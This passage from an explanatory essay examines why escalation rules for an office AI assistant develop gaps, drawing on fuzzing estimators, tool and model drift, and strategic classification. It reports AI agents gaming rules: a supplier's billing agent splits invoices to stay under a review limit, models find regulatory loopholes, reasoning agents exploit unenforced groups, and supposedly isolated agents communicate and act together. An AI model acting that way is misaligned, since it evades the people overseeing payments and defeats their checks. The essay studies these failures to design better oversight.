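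The cause is probably similar to that of the weekly bursts. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer makes many variations on it, and these soon reach the same code again. That code no longer counts as seen only once, which lowers the estimate. But the variations also bring neighbouring code within reach that was almost inaccessible before, which keeps the true discovery probability up.

The 2021 team proposed a "reset" estimator that counts only discoveries made since the latest additions to the collection. When Lee and Böhme (2025) tested it on eight programs in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program, and the average error was a factor of about 2,600. Part of the reason may be that the formula, as Lee and Böhme write it, divides the number of items seen once in the recent stretch by the length of the whole run.

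The team's other proposal keeps a separate record for each starting input and combines the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. In Liyanage's account, this "mean local" estimator was almost never too low. In the later test, it was too high by an average factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme attribute much of the excess on some programs to the high default value given to newly added inputs that the fuzzer has not yet used. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when deciding whether to stop fuzzing.

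A changing source can still be predictable if it changes in a regular way. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues forecast how quickly week-long fuzzing runs on five programs would find new code. They shuffled short stretches of each run, within which the probabilities change little, so that each stretch behaved like a sample from a fixed source. They then fitted a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales. On four of the five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard forecast from ecology. The advantage was clearest for long-range forecasts, such as those reaching up to three times the length of the run so far.

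Liyanage reports a proof that, under realistic assumptions, adaptive bias diminishes as a run gets longer, but it is not yet settled whether it does so steadily in practice. In a February 2026 research plan, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues note that the bias may shrink, level off or increase again. They propose to compare runs with and without feedback, and to use artificial programs in which every part is known to be reachable.

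### When one episode brings several discoveries

Good–Turing can also overestimate the risk, as it did in Lee and Böhme's main experiments, which used blackbox fuzzing, where the source does not change. A single input usually passes through many pieces of code, and some pieces can be reached only through others. An input that enters an unfamiliar part of the program may therefore reach dozens of pieces for the first time, and Good–Turing counts each one separately. In a small example from Lee and Böhme, six pieces of code are each reached in exactly one of five runs, which gives an impossible probability of 6/5.

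Their correction is to count runs that contain at least one such piece. The example has three, so the estimate becomes 3/5. The two counts also differ widely in real software. In a 24-hour test of the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code were reached exactly once, all of them by just 59 runs. In a further test of equal length, 58 runs reached new code, so counting runs had given an almost exact estimate, while counting pieces had given one about seven times too high.

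Lee and Böhme repeated the test 20 times on each of eight programs and calculated when a tester should stop. On the database engine SQLite, the actual discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and Good–Turing after nearly 6 hours. Across the programs, a tester who relied on Good–Turing would have wasted about seven times as much time past the proper stopping point as one who relied on the corrected estimate.

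On four programs with known crashes, even the corrected figure overstated the chance of finding a bug by an average factor of between about 40 and 350, because most new code contains no bug. An estimate based on an agent's log has the same limitation, since most new situations don't need a person.

Dependence between observations within one episode therefore raises the estimate by adding items seen once, while repetition across neighbouring episodes lowers it by removing such items. The office assistant's log avoids the increase as long as each episode has exactly one type. If the vendor instead labelled every episode by supplier, tool and document format, one strange email could add three new labels, and the vendor should count that email only once.

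### The direction of the error for a working agent

For a company that relies on the Good–Turing estimate, the dangerous changes are those that introduce a new type of situation and then repeat it quickly. The estimate will then be too low, and the error grows the more often each new type repeats. The estimate will also be too low if traffic shifts towards unseen types after the log closes. It will be too high if the log includes a launch period full of unusual situations that have since stopped occurring. If new types keep appearing at a steady rate but each occurs only once, the estimate for the next episode will be about right, but any forecast that new types will become rarer will be too optimistic.

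In greybox fuzzing, earlier results affect later inputs. The same is true of an agent's work, because people who deal with the agent learn what it lets through. But unlike most people who write to an office assistant, a fuzzer deliberately searches for new behaviour. The errors measured in fuzzing are therefore probably a better guide to the errors a persistent attacker could cause than to those that ordinary changes in billing would cause.

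A fuzzer also tests a program that stays the same. The program has a finite amount of code, so discoveries must eventually run out, and a bias that depends on new discoveries shrinks as they become rarer. There is no such limit on the new suppliers, products and software an agent can encounter. Fuzzing is the easier case in this respect, so a decline in adaptive bias there is weak evidence that an agent's estimate will improve with age.

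The vendor also has far less data. At 10,000 episodes a week, it would need about 1,900 years to collect as many observations as one of the billion-input runs. Its estimates will therefore be noisier, and a regular pattern of change will be harder to detect.

Fuzzing researchers can check an estimate by running the fuzzer longer and counting what it finds. A vendor can check its estimate by having someone read a random sample of the episodes that the assistant completed without asking. If 2% of those episodes involve situations the rules don't cover, a sample of 500 from the current week will contain about ten, give or take three. This works regardless of how this week's source of situations compares with last week's, but the reviewer has to recognise an uncovered situation when reading the episode.

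## Drift in tools, tasks and the agent itself

Most changes around an office assistant have nothing to do with its escalation rules. Staff ask for new things, companies merge, vendors redesign their software and AI companies replace their models. Such drift can open a gap in four ways:

| What changes | Example | How a gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | Staff start asking the assistant to set up shared folders | A rare uncovered situation becomes common |
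| The right response to the same input | The company sells a division whose staff keep their old email addresses | The rule treats outsiders as colleagues |
| Tools, interfaces and web pages | The payment tool gains a "repeat monthly" option | The rule checks one payment when the assistant has authorised twelve |
| The agent's own model | The new model states higher confidence than the old one | The same threshold lets more mistakes through |

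### What a monitor can detect

Let x be everything the log records about an episode, such as the sender, the amount and the tool, and let y be the right response, either to act or to escalate. Their joint probability has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Different cases arrive, but the right response to each case is the same as before. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the right response to the same case changes.

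A monitor can detect covariate shift from inputs alone, by comparing this month's with last month's. Suppose requests to share folders rise from 0.2% to 1% of the assistant's 3,000 monthly episodes, or from 6 to 30. Counting requests by category will reveal this rise if folder sharing is one of the categories. The rules have the same gap, but the assistant now encounters it five times as often.

Concept shift can leave the input distribution P(x) unchanged. Any statistic computed from the inputs then keeps the same distribution too, so no input monitor can detect the shift. Suppose the company merges with its largest supplier. Messages to the supplier look the same, but the recipients are no longer outsiders. The approval rule now causes needless escalations, and staff will soon complain. When the company later sells its catering division, messages to the division's staff also look the same,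 but the recipients are now outsiders. The rule doesn't fire, and nobody is likely to complain about the missed escalations.

Someone has to label current episodes to find a change in the right response, because old labels record what used to be right. The random sample used to measure the uncovered share can also be used for this. If the right response has changed in 1% of episodes, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing a mixture of ordinary, flagged and known boundary cases, since reviewing only cases where the monitor and a human disagree measures problems the monitor has already found. The ordinary cases matter most for finding gaps, because gaps don't get flagged.

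### Longer tasks and less approval

Some of the best public data on how delegated work changes come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. A monitor that tracked only typical turns would have shown almost no change, even though an agent can take the most steps before a person looks at its work during the longest turns.

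The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users also changed how they supervised. Newer users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic therefore argues that they have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This protects them against mistakes they notice, but less well against a gap in the escalation rules, because the agent may appear to be working normally.

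Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, and findings about programmers may not apply to office managers. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Delegated work has kept growing, though. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

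### Tools and web pages that change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and a public registry lists the servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, which means the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Kraishan found that 370 servers had kept their name but moved to a different host, and writes that most of these moves were surely routine migrations.

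Agents cope with such changes unevenly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 201 tasks, using a language model to rewrite 123 servers in ways that resembled real updates but kept the original functions working. After five rounds of changes, task-completion scores fell by 13.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them made little difference. The paper also tested real past versions of servers, on which the same three models scored 12.3%, 11.7% and 4.1% lower than on current versions. That comparison goes from newer to older versions, and the lower scores may be partly because the tasks were designed around current tools.

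New tools also create gaps in escalation rules, because a list of actions that need approval can't name tools that didn't exist when the company wrote it. If the file service adds a "publish to web" function, the assistant can use it the same day, even though the list has no trigger for it.

Web pages change too. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested small open models on the same 231 goals across six versions of three websites, with the versions imitating designs from different eras. One model that worked from screenshots with labelled elements succeeded between 2.6% and 21.4% of the time, depending on the version. When it read the page's code instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. Training a model on only the oldest design raised its success rate on that design from 22.0% to 23.0%, but lowered it from 18.8% to 9.7% on the version that represents today's web.

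These experiments measured task completion, not escalation. An error message gives an agent a reason to stop and ask. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs, cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A changed tool that returns a believable wrong amount is therefore more dangerous than one that returns an error, because the 500-dollar rule depends on the amount.

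### The same threshold with a new model

Suppose the assistant must ask a person whenever its confidence in a decision is below 95%. With the old model, 20 of 100 daily decisions fell below that level. With the new model only 5 do, so 15 decisions a day no longer reach a person. A check still costs 5 dollars and a mistake 100. If the new model gets 88% of those 15 decisions right, the company saves 75 dollars a day in checks but loses 180 in mistakes. If it gets 98% right, the mistakes cost only 30 dollars and the company saves money overall. Handoffs fall by three-quarters in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the change helped.

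Models can need or use very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' implicit thresholds for escalating differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 between two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family. They concluded that nobody can predict these thresholds from a model's architecture or size. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studied a related decision, when an assistant listening to a conversation should offer a hint. To keep false alarms at 2%, six models needed thresholds ranging from 0.205 to 0.725. In the worst case, running one model at another's threshold lowered its F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 28 points.

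A newer model is not always safer, because its confidence estimates can be less accurate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the least accurate estimates of any model tested, worse than those of the previous generation. Measuring confidence by how often a model repeats its own answer doesn't avoid the problem. In a small test on 48 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, yet it was not the most accurate of the three Claude models tested. A rule that escalated below 80% agreement would have stopped it on only about one question in eight.

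Other results are more reassuring. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the stated confidence of post-2025 GPT, Claude and Gemini models matches their accuracy better than that of earlier generations, at least with prompts designed for the purpose. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration got worse between the first and last rounds of fine-tuning in 110 of 216 set-ups, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. A threshold may well still work after a model change, but the company has to test it to find out.

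That test is easier than finding the effects of a merger. For the rule, a new model amounts to concept shift, since the same stated 95% now calls for a different response. But the right answers to old cases haven't changed, so the company can run the new model on cases that people have already labelled. With 200 cases scored near the threshold, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two percentage points, which is small enough to tell 88% from 95%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes also measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, escalating or acting. Comparing the outcomes picks out the cases that need inspection, but it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and it misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

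### How far versioning and reviews go

A well-run company might not find this drift alarming, because much of it is slow, much is announced in advance, and some recurs every year. A merger takes months to complete, and a person can review the rules before each tax season. Providers announce when they will retire a model, as *AI Assurance* (2026) notes in its guide to testing business AI systems. The company can then write a new rule before the new situation arrives, which cuts the repair lag to zero.

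The registry data partly support this view. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the MCP registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the entries observed over at least ten intervals never changed. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, compared with the 35.8% predicted by compounding the daily rate of change. The prediction was too high because most changes were to servers that had changed before, with the most active 5% of servers producing 61% of the changes. Kraishan's higher figures cover only servers with several versions, over a period of up to eleven months.

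Agents can also recover from many changes. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in descriptions and added look-alike tools, which caused most of the failures. They then added a layer to check each tool call against the current interface and prompt the model to correct invalid calls. It repaired 19 of 22 failures caused by the changes on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another, and broke nothing that had worked. In Liu and colleagues' test, a memory module restored about half of the performance GPT-5.4 had lost. For updates to the model itself, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes setting out how the model may behave in written contracts and automatically blocking any update that violates them.

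These measures probably cover most ordinary drift. They work less well when the company doesn't know something has changed, or when a tool call is still valid but has a different effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested only changes that kept each tool's meaning the same.

### Changes without notice

The company that uses an agent usually doesn't run the model behind it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 commercial model endpoints, the addresses through which customers use a model, for over four months. It compared the probabilities the models gave to the first word or word fragment of a reply, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. At five of the ten providers, endpoints changed between 0.9 and 2.2 times a year on average. If changes happen at random at the higher rate, there is a 42% chance of at least one in any quarter, and a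 quarterly review would find a change about six weeks after it happened, on average.

The same method offers a possible remedy, since hourly checks of one endpoint cost only about 14 cents a year. But an alarm shows only that the model has changed, so the company still has to test its threshold. Conventional monitors of error rates are less useful because, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), silent updates don't trigger them, and detection takes between a day and several weeks. The effects of these updates can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a drop in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version, although formatting alone can lower such a measure.

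Tools are no easier to hold still. Kraishan recommends that users record a server's host and package on first use and get a warning if either changes. Bharti recommends a new audit whenever a description changes, plus regular sweeps of the whole registry, because about half of all description changes occur on newly arrived servers. Neither method covers what a tool actually does. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, and Bharti tracked entries in the registry rather than the live tools. *ProbeID* (2026) ran 18 real servers and compared their outputs over 24 hours. Twelve tools gave different results, four of them by more than their own normal variation. The paper concludes that fixing a tool's version does not fix its behaviour, and it proposes checking behaviour at the time of use. (Changes that an attacker makes to a tool on purpose are a separate problem.)

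The mix of tasks has no version number, and nobody issues a change notice when staff begin to trust the assistant with longer jobs.

### Changes that combine

Two changes that are harmless separately can open a gap together. Suppose the assistant's payment tool used to convert every amount into dollars, and an update makes it report amounts in the account's currency. The update has no effect on a company with only a dollar account, and opening an account in pounds would have been harmless before the update. After both changes, an invoice for 450 pounds, or about 600 dollars, passes without review because the tool reports it as 450, which is below the 500-dollar limit.

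Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how hard it can be to untangle overlapping changes. In March and April 2026 the company made three changes to Claude Code: it lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction had shown no harm in weeks of internal testing, but it reduced coding quality when combined with other changes to the prompt. Anthropic fixed the three problems after 34, 15 and 4 days respectively.

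None of these changes was about escalation, but some could affect it. *ConfidenceBench* found that GPT-5 models' confidence estimates were less accurate at low reasoning effort than at the standard setting, so a change in the default effort could alter what a confidence threshold means even if the model's name stays the same. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may also lose a doubt that would have led it to escalate. Anthropic controlled every component involved, but a company that buys its model, payment tool and file service from three vendors would have less information about such changes.

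*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a tool's interface changes, the usage patterns an agent has stored for it become invalid, and that few systems track versions in memory. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) reports that no one has tested how well agents adapt in that situation.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 12 changes in a quarter make 66 pairs. *AI Assurance* recommends testing simultaneous changes to the model and prompt first separately, then together. Testing the complete current system avoids testing each pair, but such a test usually replays past cases. The office assistant would pass it because the company has never had an invoice in pounds to include.

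## Other people and agents who adapt to the rule

Unlike drift, which would happen even if the company had no escalation rules, strategic adaptation happens because of them. The company relies on invoice size to identify large purchases, but its 500-dollar limit gives suppliers a reason to send smaller invoices, which makes invoice size a less reliable sign.

### How each repair creates the next case

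A supplier's billing agent has to bill 1,800 dollars for a job. It has been told to bring the money in quickly, and its records show that invoices above 500 dollars take three weeks to be paid, so it sends four invoices for 450 dollars each. The office assistant pays them all, and no person looks at the job.

An audit finds this, so the company now requires a person to approve any payment that brings a supplier's total for the week above 1,000 dollars, which the third invoice would do. But the supplier's owner has a second business, and the agent bills 900 dollars through each, again in invoices of 450. The company then starts adding up payments by owner, and the supplier asks an independent subcontractor to bill the company directly for half the work.

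Every repair stops the case that prompted it, but it also gives the supplier a reason to do something that was pointless before. Before the cap, the supplier gained nothing by billing through a second company, so a log of 10,000 episodes might not include an example, and a longer log wouldn't have helped. The cap also means that a person must now check an honest supplier who did three unrelated 400-dollar jobs in one week.

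In the earlier formula r × L, new types arrive at their own pace. Here the next one arrives in response to the repair. If the company takes L weeks to close a gap and the supplier then takes S weeks to find another way round, a gap is open for L/(L + S) of the time:

| Time to repair (L) | Time to find the next workaround (S) | Share of time with an open gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 25% |
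| 4 weeks | 1 day | 97% |
| 1 day | 12 weeks | 1.2% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |

If automation makes both sides ten times faster, the share stays the same. The cycle ends only when the supplier would lose more than it gains from the next workaround.

### What it costs to get round a rule

That cost is central to strategic classification, the study of rules for sorting people who can change how they appear. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that gives each case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant knows the rule and can make a case x look like y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant disguises a rejected case whenever an acceptable disguise costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision on the disguised case to be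 right for the original.

For the office assistant, "accept" means paying without approval. Suppose the company wants a person to see every job worth more than 500 dollars. A supplier can make a job look up to 150 dollars smaller before the trouble outweighs the benefit, perhaps by moving delivery charges to another customer account. A company that anticipates this sets its limit at 350 dollars. Only suppliers with jobs of up to 500 dollars can get down to that limit, so every decision is correct, but a supplier with an honest 400-dollar job also has to make it look smaller.

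Splitting invoices is harder to deal with because it takes almost no effort and can make a job of any size look small, so no limit on single invoices will separate large jobs from small ones. The company needs to check something that is hard to fake, such as who owns the bank account.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best rule when the costs of gaming it have a simple structure. For example, the cost of appearing to own 100 books might be the price of the extra books. On spam review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the spammers' costs were only roughly estimated. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar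 result for finding a rule that no small change would improve.

These are worst-case results about large problems, and a company with three rules could try many limits. A bigger difficulty is that Jury must know in advance every form a case can take and what each one costs. The company had no entry for "bill through a second company" when it wrote the first rule.

### When repeated repair settles down

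Instead of modelling its suppliers, the company could keep adjusting the rule to the latest data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such adjustments converge on a stable rule. Their theorem is the best argument against the idea that rule-writers and those who adapt to their rules must keep responding to each other forever.

Let θ be the rule's adjustable settings, such as a payment limit, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using the rule. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule does on case z. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have done best on the cases produced by the previous ones:

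θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ_t)

A rule is performatively stable if retraining returns the same rule. Retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the cases respond. When the settings change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε units. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
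- The strong convexity γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings. If γ is large, the data point clearly to one answer.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the cases or the settings change. If β is small, a modest change in the cases has little effect on the best settings.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the adjustments shrink towards zero.

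Suppose the company resets its limit every month to the average invoice, which minimises the squared error, for which γ/β is 1. Suppliers bill more when the limit is higher. The average invoice is 200 dollars plus half the limit, so ε is 0.5. Starting from 500 dollars, the limit falls to 450, 425 and 412.50, and approaches 400. If the average invoice were instead 1.2 times the limit minus 80 dollars, the limit would rise from 500 to 520, then 544, and keep moving away from 400.

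The condition is easier to meet when some cases don't respond to the rule. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if the rule doesn't affect a fraction α of the distribution, the factor shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If 60% of suppliers ignored the limit and the others had a response of 1.2, the factor would be 0.48 and the limit would settle.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that under similar conditions a stable rule is close to the best one. However, which rule is best depends on which mistakes the loss includes. If the company never audits small invoices, retraining may settle on a limit that lets split invoices through, and the company will see no reason in its own figures to change it.

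### Whether escalation rules meet the conditions

The average invoice changes smoothly with the limit, but an escalation decision is yes or no. A supplier whose invoice is one dollar over the limit waits three weeks, so a small change in the limit can move a whole cluster of invoices. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 0 if the setting is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then switches the setting between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met.

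Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that no single cut-off is stable for any mixture of people who adapt perfectly and people who never adapt, and that retraining makes the cut-off swing between two values. In the invoice example, the 350-dollar limit worked because every supplier with a job between 350 and 500 dollars disguised it. If some suppliers never adapt, their honest 400-dollar invoices go to a person unnecessarily. Audits find nothing wrong between 350 and 500 dollars, because the suppliers who adapt have already moved below 350, so the company raises the limit to 500. Suppliers with jobs of up to 650 dollars then disguise them to get under the new limit, and the company has to lower it again.

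Their solution relies on real people adapting imperfectly. If people miss the cut-off by random amounts, their combined response becomes smooth enough for stable rules to exist again. They cite evidence that people do miss it. Lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their better loans, yet data from 2003 show no jump in the number of borrowers at that score. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants who knew exactly how an app scored them generally changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. New York's school exit exams did show a jump at the pass mark, because teachers were adjusting scores during grading, but the jump disappeared after the grading procedure was reformed.

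A billing agent that knows the limit and can set an invoice to the cent is more like those teachers than like the borrowers, so the reassuring evidence about people may not apply to software that acts for them.

The company could add the randomness itself. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, suggests that a government might announce that a tax benefit requires holding an asset for somewhere between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. Likewise, the company could set its limit somewhere between 300 and 500 dollars and keep the exact figure secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions. A supplier's agent could locate a fixed limit to within about 6 dollars with five test invoices, halving the range each time, so the company would have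 to draw a new limit regularly.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same rule always produces the same distribution, whenever someone deploys it, which is harder to defend. Suppliers break this assumption when they learn new tactics. A 500-dollar limit leads to split invoices this year and might lead to subcontractor bills next year. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people who learn are difficult to model because the set of actions open to them is large and keeps changing. The company's repairs don't fit the theorem either. Lowering a limit changes θ, but adding up payments by owner introduces a feature that the old rule didn't have.

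This removes a guarantee that escalation will stop, but costs may still stop it. If a second company costs 300 dollars to set up and avoiding a review is worth 40 dollars per job, a supplier recovers the setup cost only on the eighth job. An occasional supplier won't bother, but a regular one might, and a software vendor that bills for a thousand suppliers can spread the cost of finding a workaround over all of them.

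### What tax law shows about repairs

Tax and company law offer the longest record of rules being made and repaired. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a law in a way that defeats the policy behind it. She draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan.

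One of her examples closely resembles the split invoices. British employers owed national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but was easy for employees to turn into cash.

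Broader wording did not end such cycles. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company had to include another in its accounts if it owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. To keep debts out of their accounts, firms would own exactly half of another company, appoint half its directors and give those directors two votes each. In 1989 Parliament introduced a deliberately general test of whether the parent actually exercised control. Firms responded by setting up 50–50 joint ventures and claiming that neither partner exercised control.

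Levmore, commenting on an article by the legal scholar David Weisbach, says lawmakers have a first-mover disadvantage because taxpayers design their transactions after reading the rules. Uncommon transactions become common, and "slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so." The uncovered share can rise or fall when traffic shifts for unrelated reasons, but when traffic shifts because people are looking for uncovered cases, the share will be near the upper limit of the earlier bound.

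The law's main response is a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities judge an arrangement by its substance rather than its form. But people can then no longer tell from the text alone what they will owe. Choi writes in *The substantive canons of tax law* that American anti-abuse tests have produced inconsistency and confusion, partly because judges disagree in practice about whether to consider the statute itself.

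Pressure for certainty also tends to turn general rules back into specific ones. A British accounting standard that told companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts. Critics demanded guidance, and some companies then treated the resulting examples as new rules to work around. In the Ramsay case, which introduced a substance-over-form approach to British tax avoidance, the judges remarked that the scheme was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Later schemes took longer and included a business purpose, recorded in careful minutes.

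Regulators may also hesitate to use such powers. By 2001, the panel that enforced British accounting rules had never used its power to override literal compliance against creative accounting. McBarnet points out that a loss in court could encourage more avoidance, while uncertainty about an untested power may deter some people. Her examples are schemes that succeeded, so they don't show what proportion of repairs to the rules worked. The schemes also involved sums large enough to pay for expert advice.

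### When searching for loopholes becomes cheap

A billing agent can look for a way around the rules at little extra cost, even to speed up an 1,800-dollar invoice that wouldn't justify hiring a tax lawyer. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model does this. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations from which they had removed later amendments. They showed the model the rules and how its results would be scored, but did not tell it to look for loopholes. After training on the scores, the model had found strategies matching 61% of the removed amendments. Without that training, the same model found 54% when given as many attempts, so it already had much of the ability.

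After each round, the set-up prohibited the loopholes that had succeeded. The model then moved on to subtler loopholes, and Liu and colleagues report that the process did not settle. Another language model simulated the consequences and judged the matches, although human reviewers agreed with 93 of the 100 judgements they checked. The original model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes.

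Clearer rules can make this search easier. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from their profits and copy successful competitors. When the rules became easier for machines to read, the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Regular updates to the rules lowered the index to 0.194 but left 40.9% of firms near the limit.

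Another design, which randomly varied audits and triggered action on signs of actual harm, worked better with the same expected number of audits. Harm fell to 0.177 and the share near the limit to 38.0%. In a smaller set of runs, removing the harm check raised harm to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. The simulation assumes that staying close to the limit is cheaper for firms, so it shows how gaming can develop but doesn't predict how much to expect. For the office assistant, a similar check would compare total spending on a job with the work delivered, regardless of the number of invoices or companies.

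### Many learning agents at once

So far one side has written rules and the other has adapted. When many agents learn at the same time, each is part of the others' environment. For one agent, the chance that situation s leads to situation s′ after its action a is

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is another agent's action, and π₂ gives the probability that it takes that action in situation s. If the second agent learns, π₂ changes, and so does P₁, even if the underlying world P stays the same. As each agent learns, the other's past experience becomes less reliable. A note in the billing agent's memory that invoices under 500 dollars clear faster is enough to cause this, without retraining a model.

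A delay in repairing the rule does more harm when others copy the exploit. If one supplier starts splitting its invoices and the number of suppliers doing so doubles every week, a repair that takes four weeks allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15, supplier-weeks of split invoices, compared with four if no one copied the first supplier.

Such systems might still settle, as many human markets do. Experiments with people in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, have long served as a benchmark for how prices approach the level at which supply meets demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language-model agents in these auctions. Prices did not reliably reach that level, and converged less well than in human markets. The auctions had no escalation rules, but the result is a reason to doubt that agents will settle wherever people would.

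Agents may also choose which rules apply to them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose an institution, decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and rewarded or punished one another. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment of this type in which models tuned for reasoning chose the group without enforcement and exploited it, while agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated. A billing agent with several ways to submit an invoice could similarly learn to use whichever has the fewest checks. Rule-writers also cannot assume that separate agents will act independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, and many of them had acted together.

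Research on matching, for example of pupils to schools, offers a more hopeful result. Some procedures reward applicants for misreporting their preferences. The Boston mechanism does so because it fills places by first choices, which makes it risky to list a popular school first. Under strategy-proof procedures, nobody can gain by misreporting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents misreported thoroughly under the Boston mechanism when doing so helped them, but that strategy-proof procedures worked even better with agents than with people. Some models were exceptions, especially in a simulated labour market.

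The company could apply the same idea by removing the reward for splitting invoices. If a person reviewed large invoices within a day, a supplier who only wanted quick payment would have little reason to send four small invoices instead of one large one. A supplier who was overcharging would still want to avoid the review.

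## Inputs crafted to fall outside the rules

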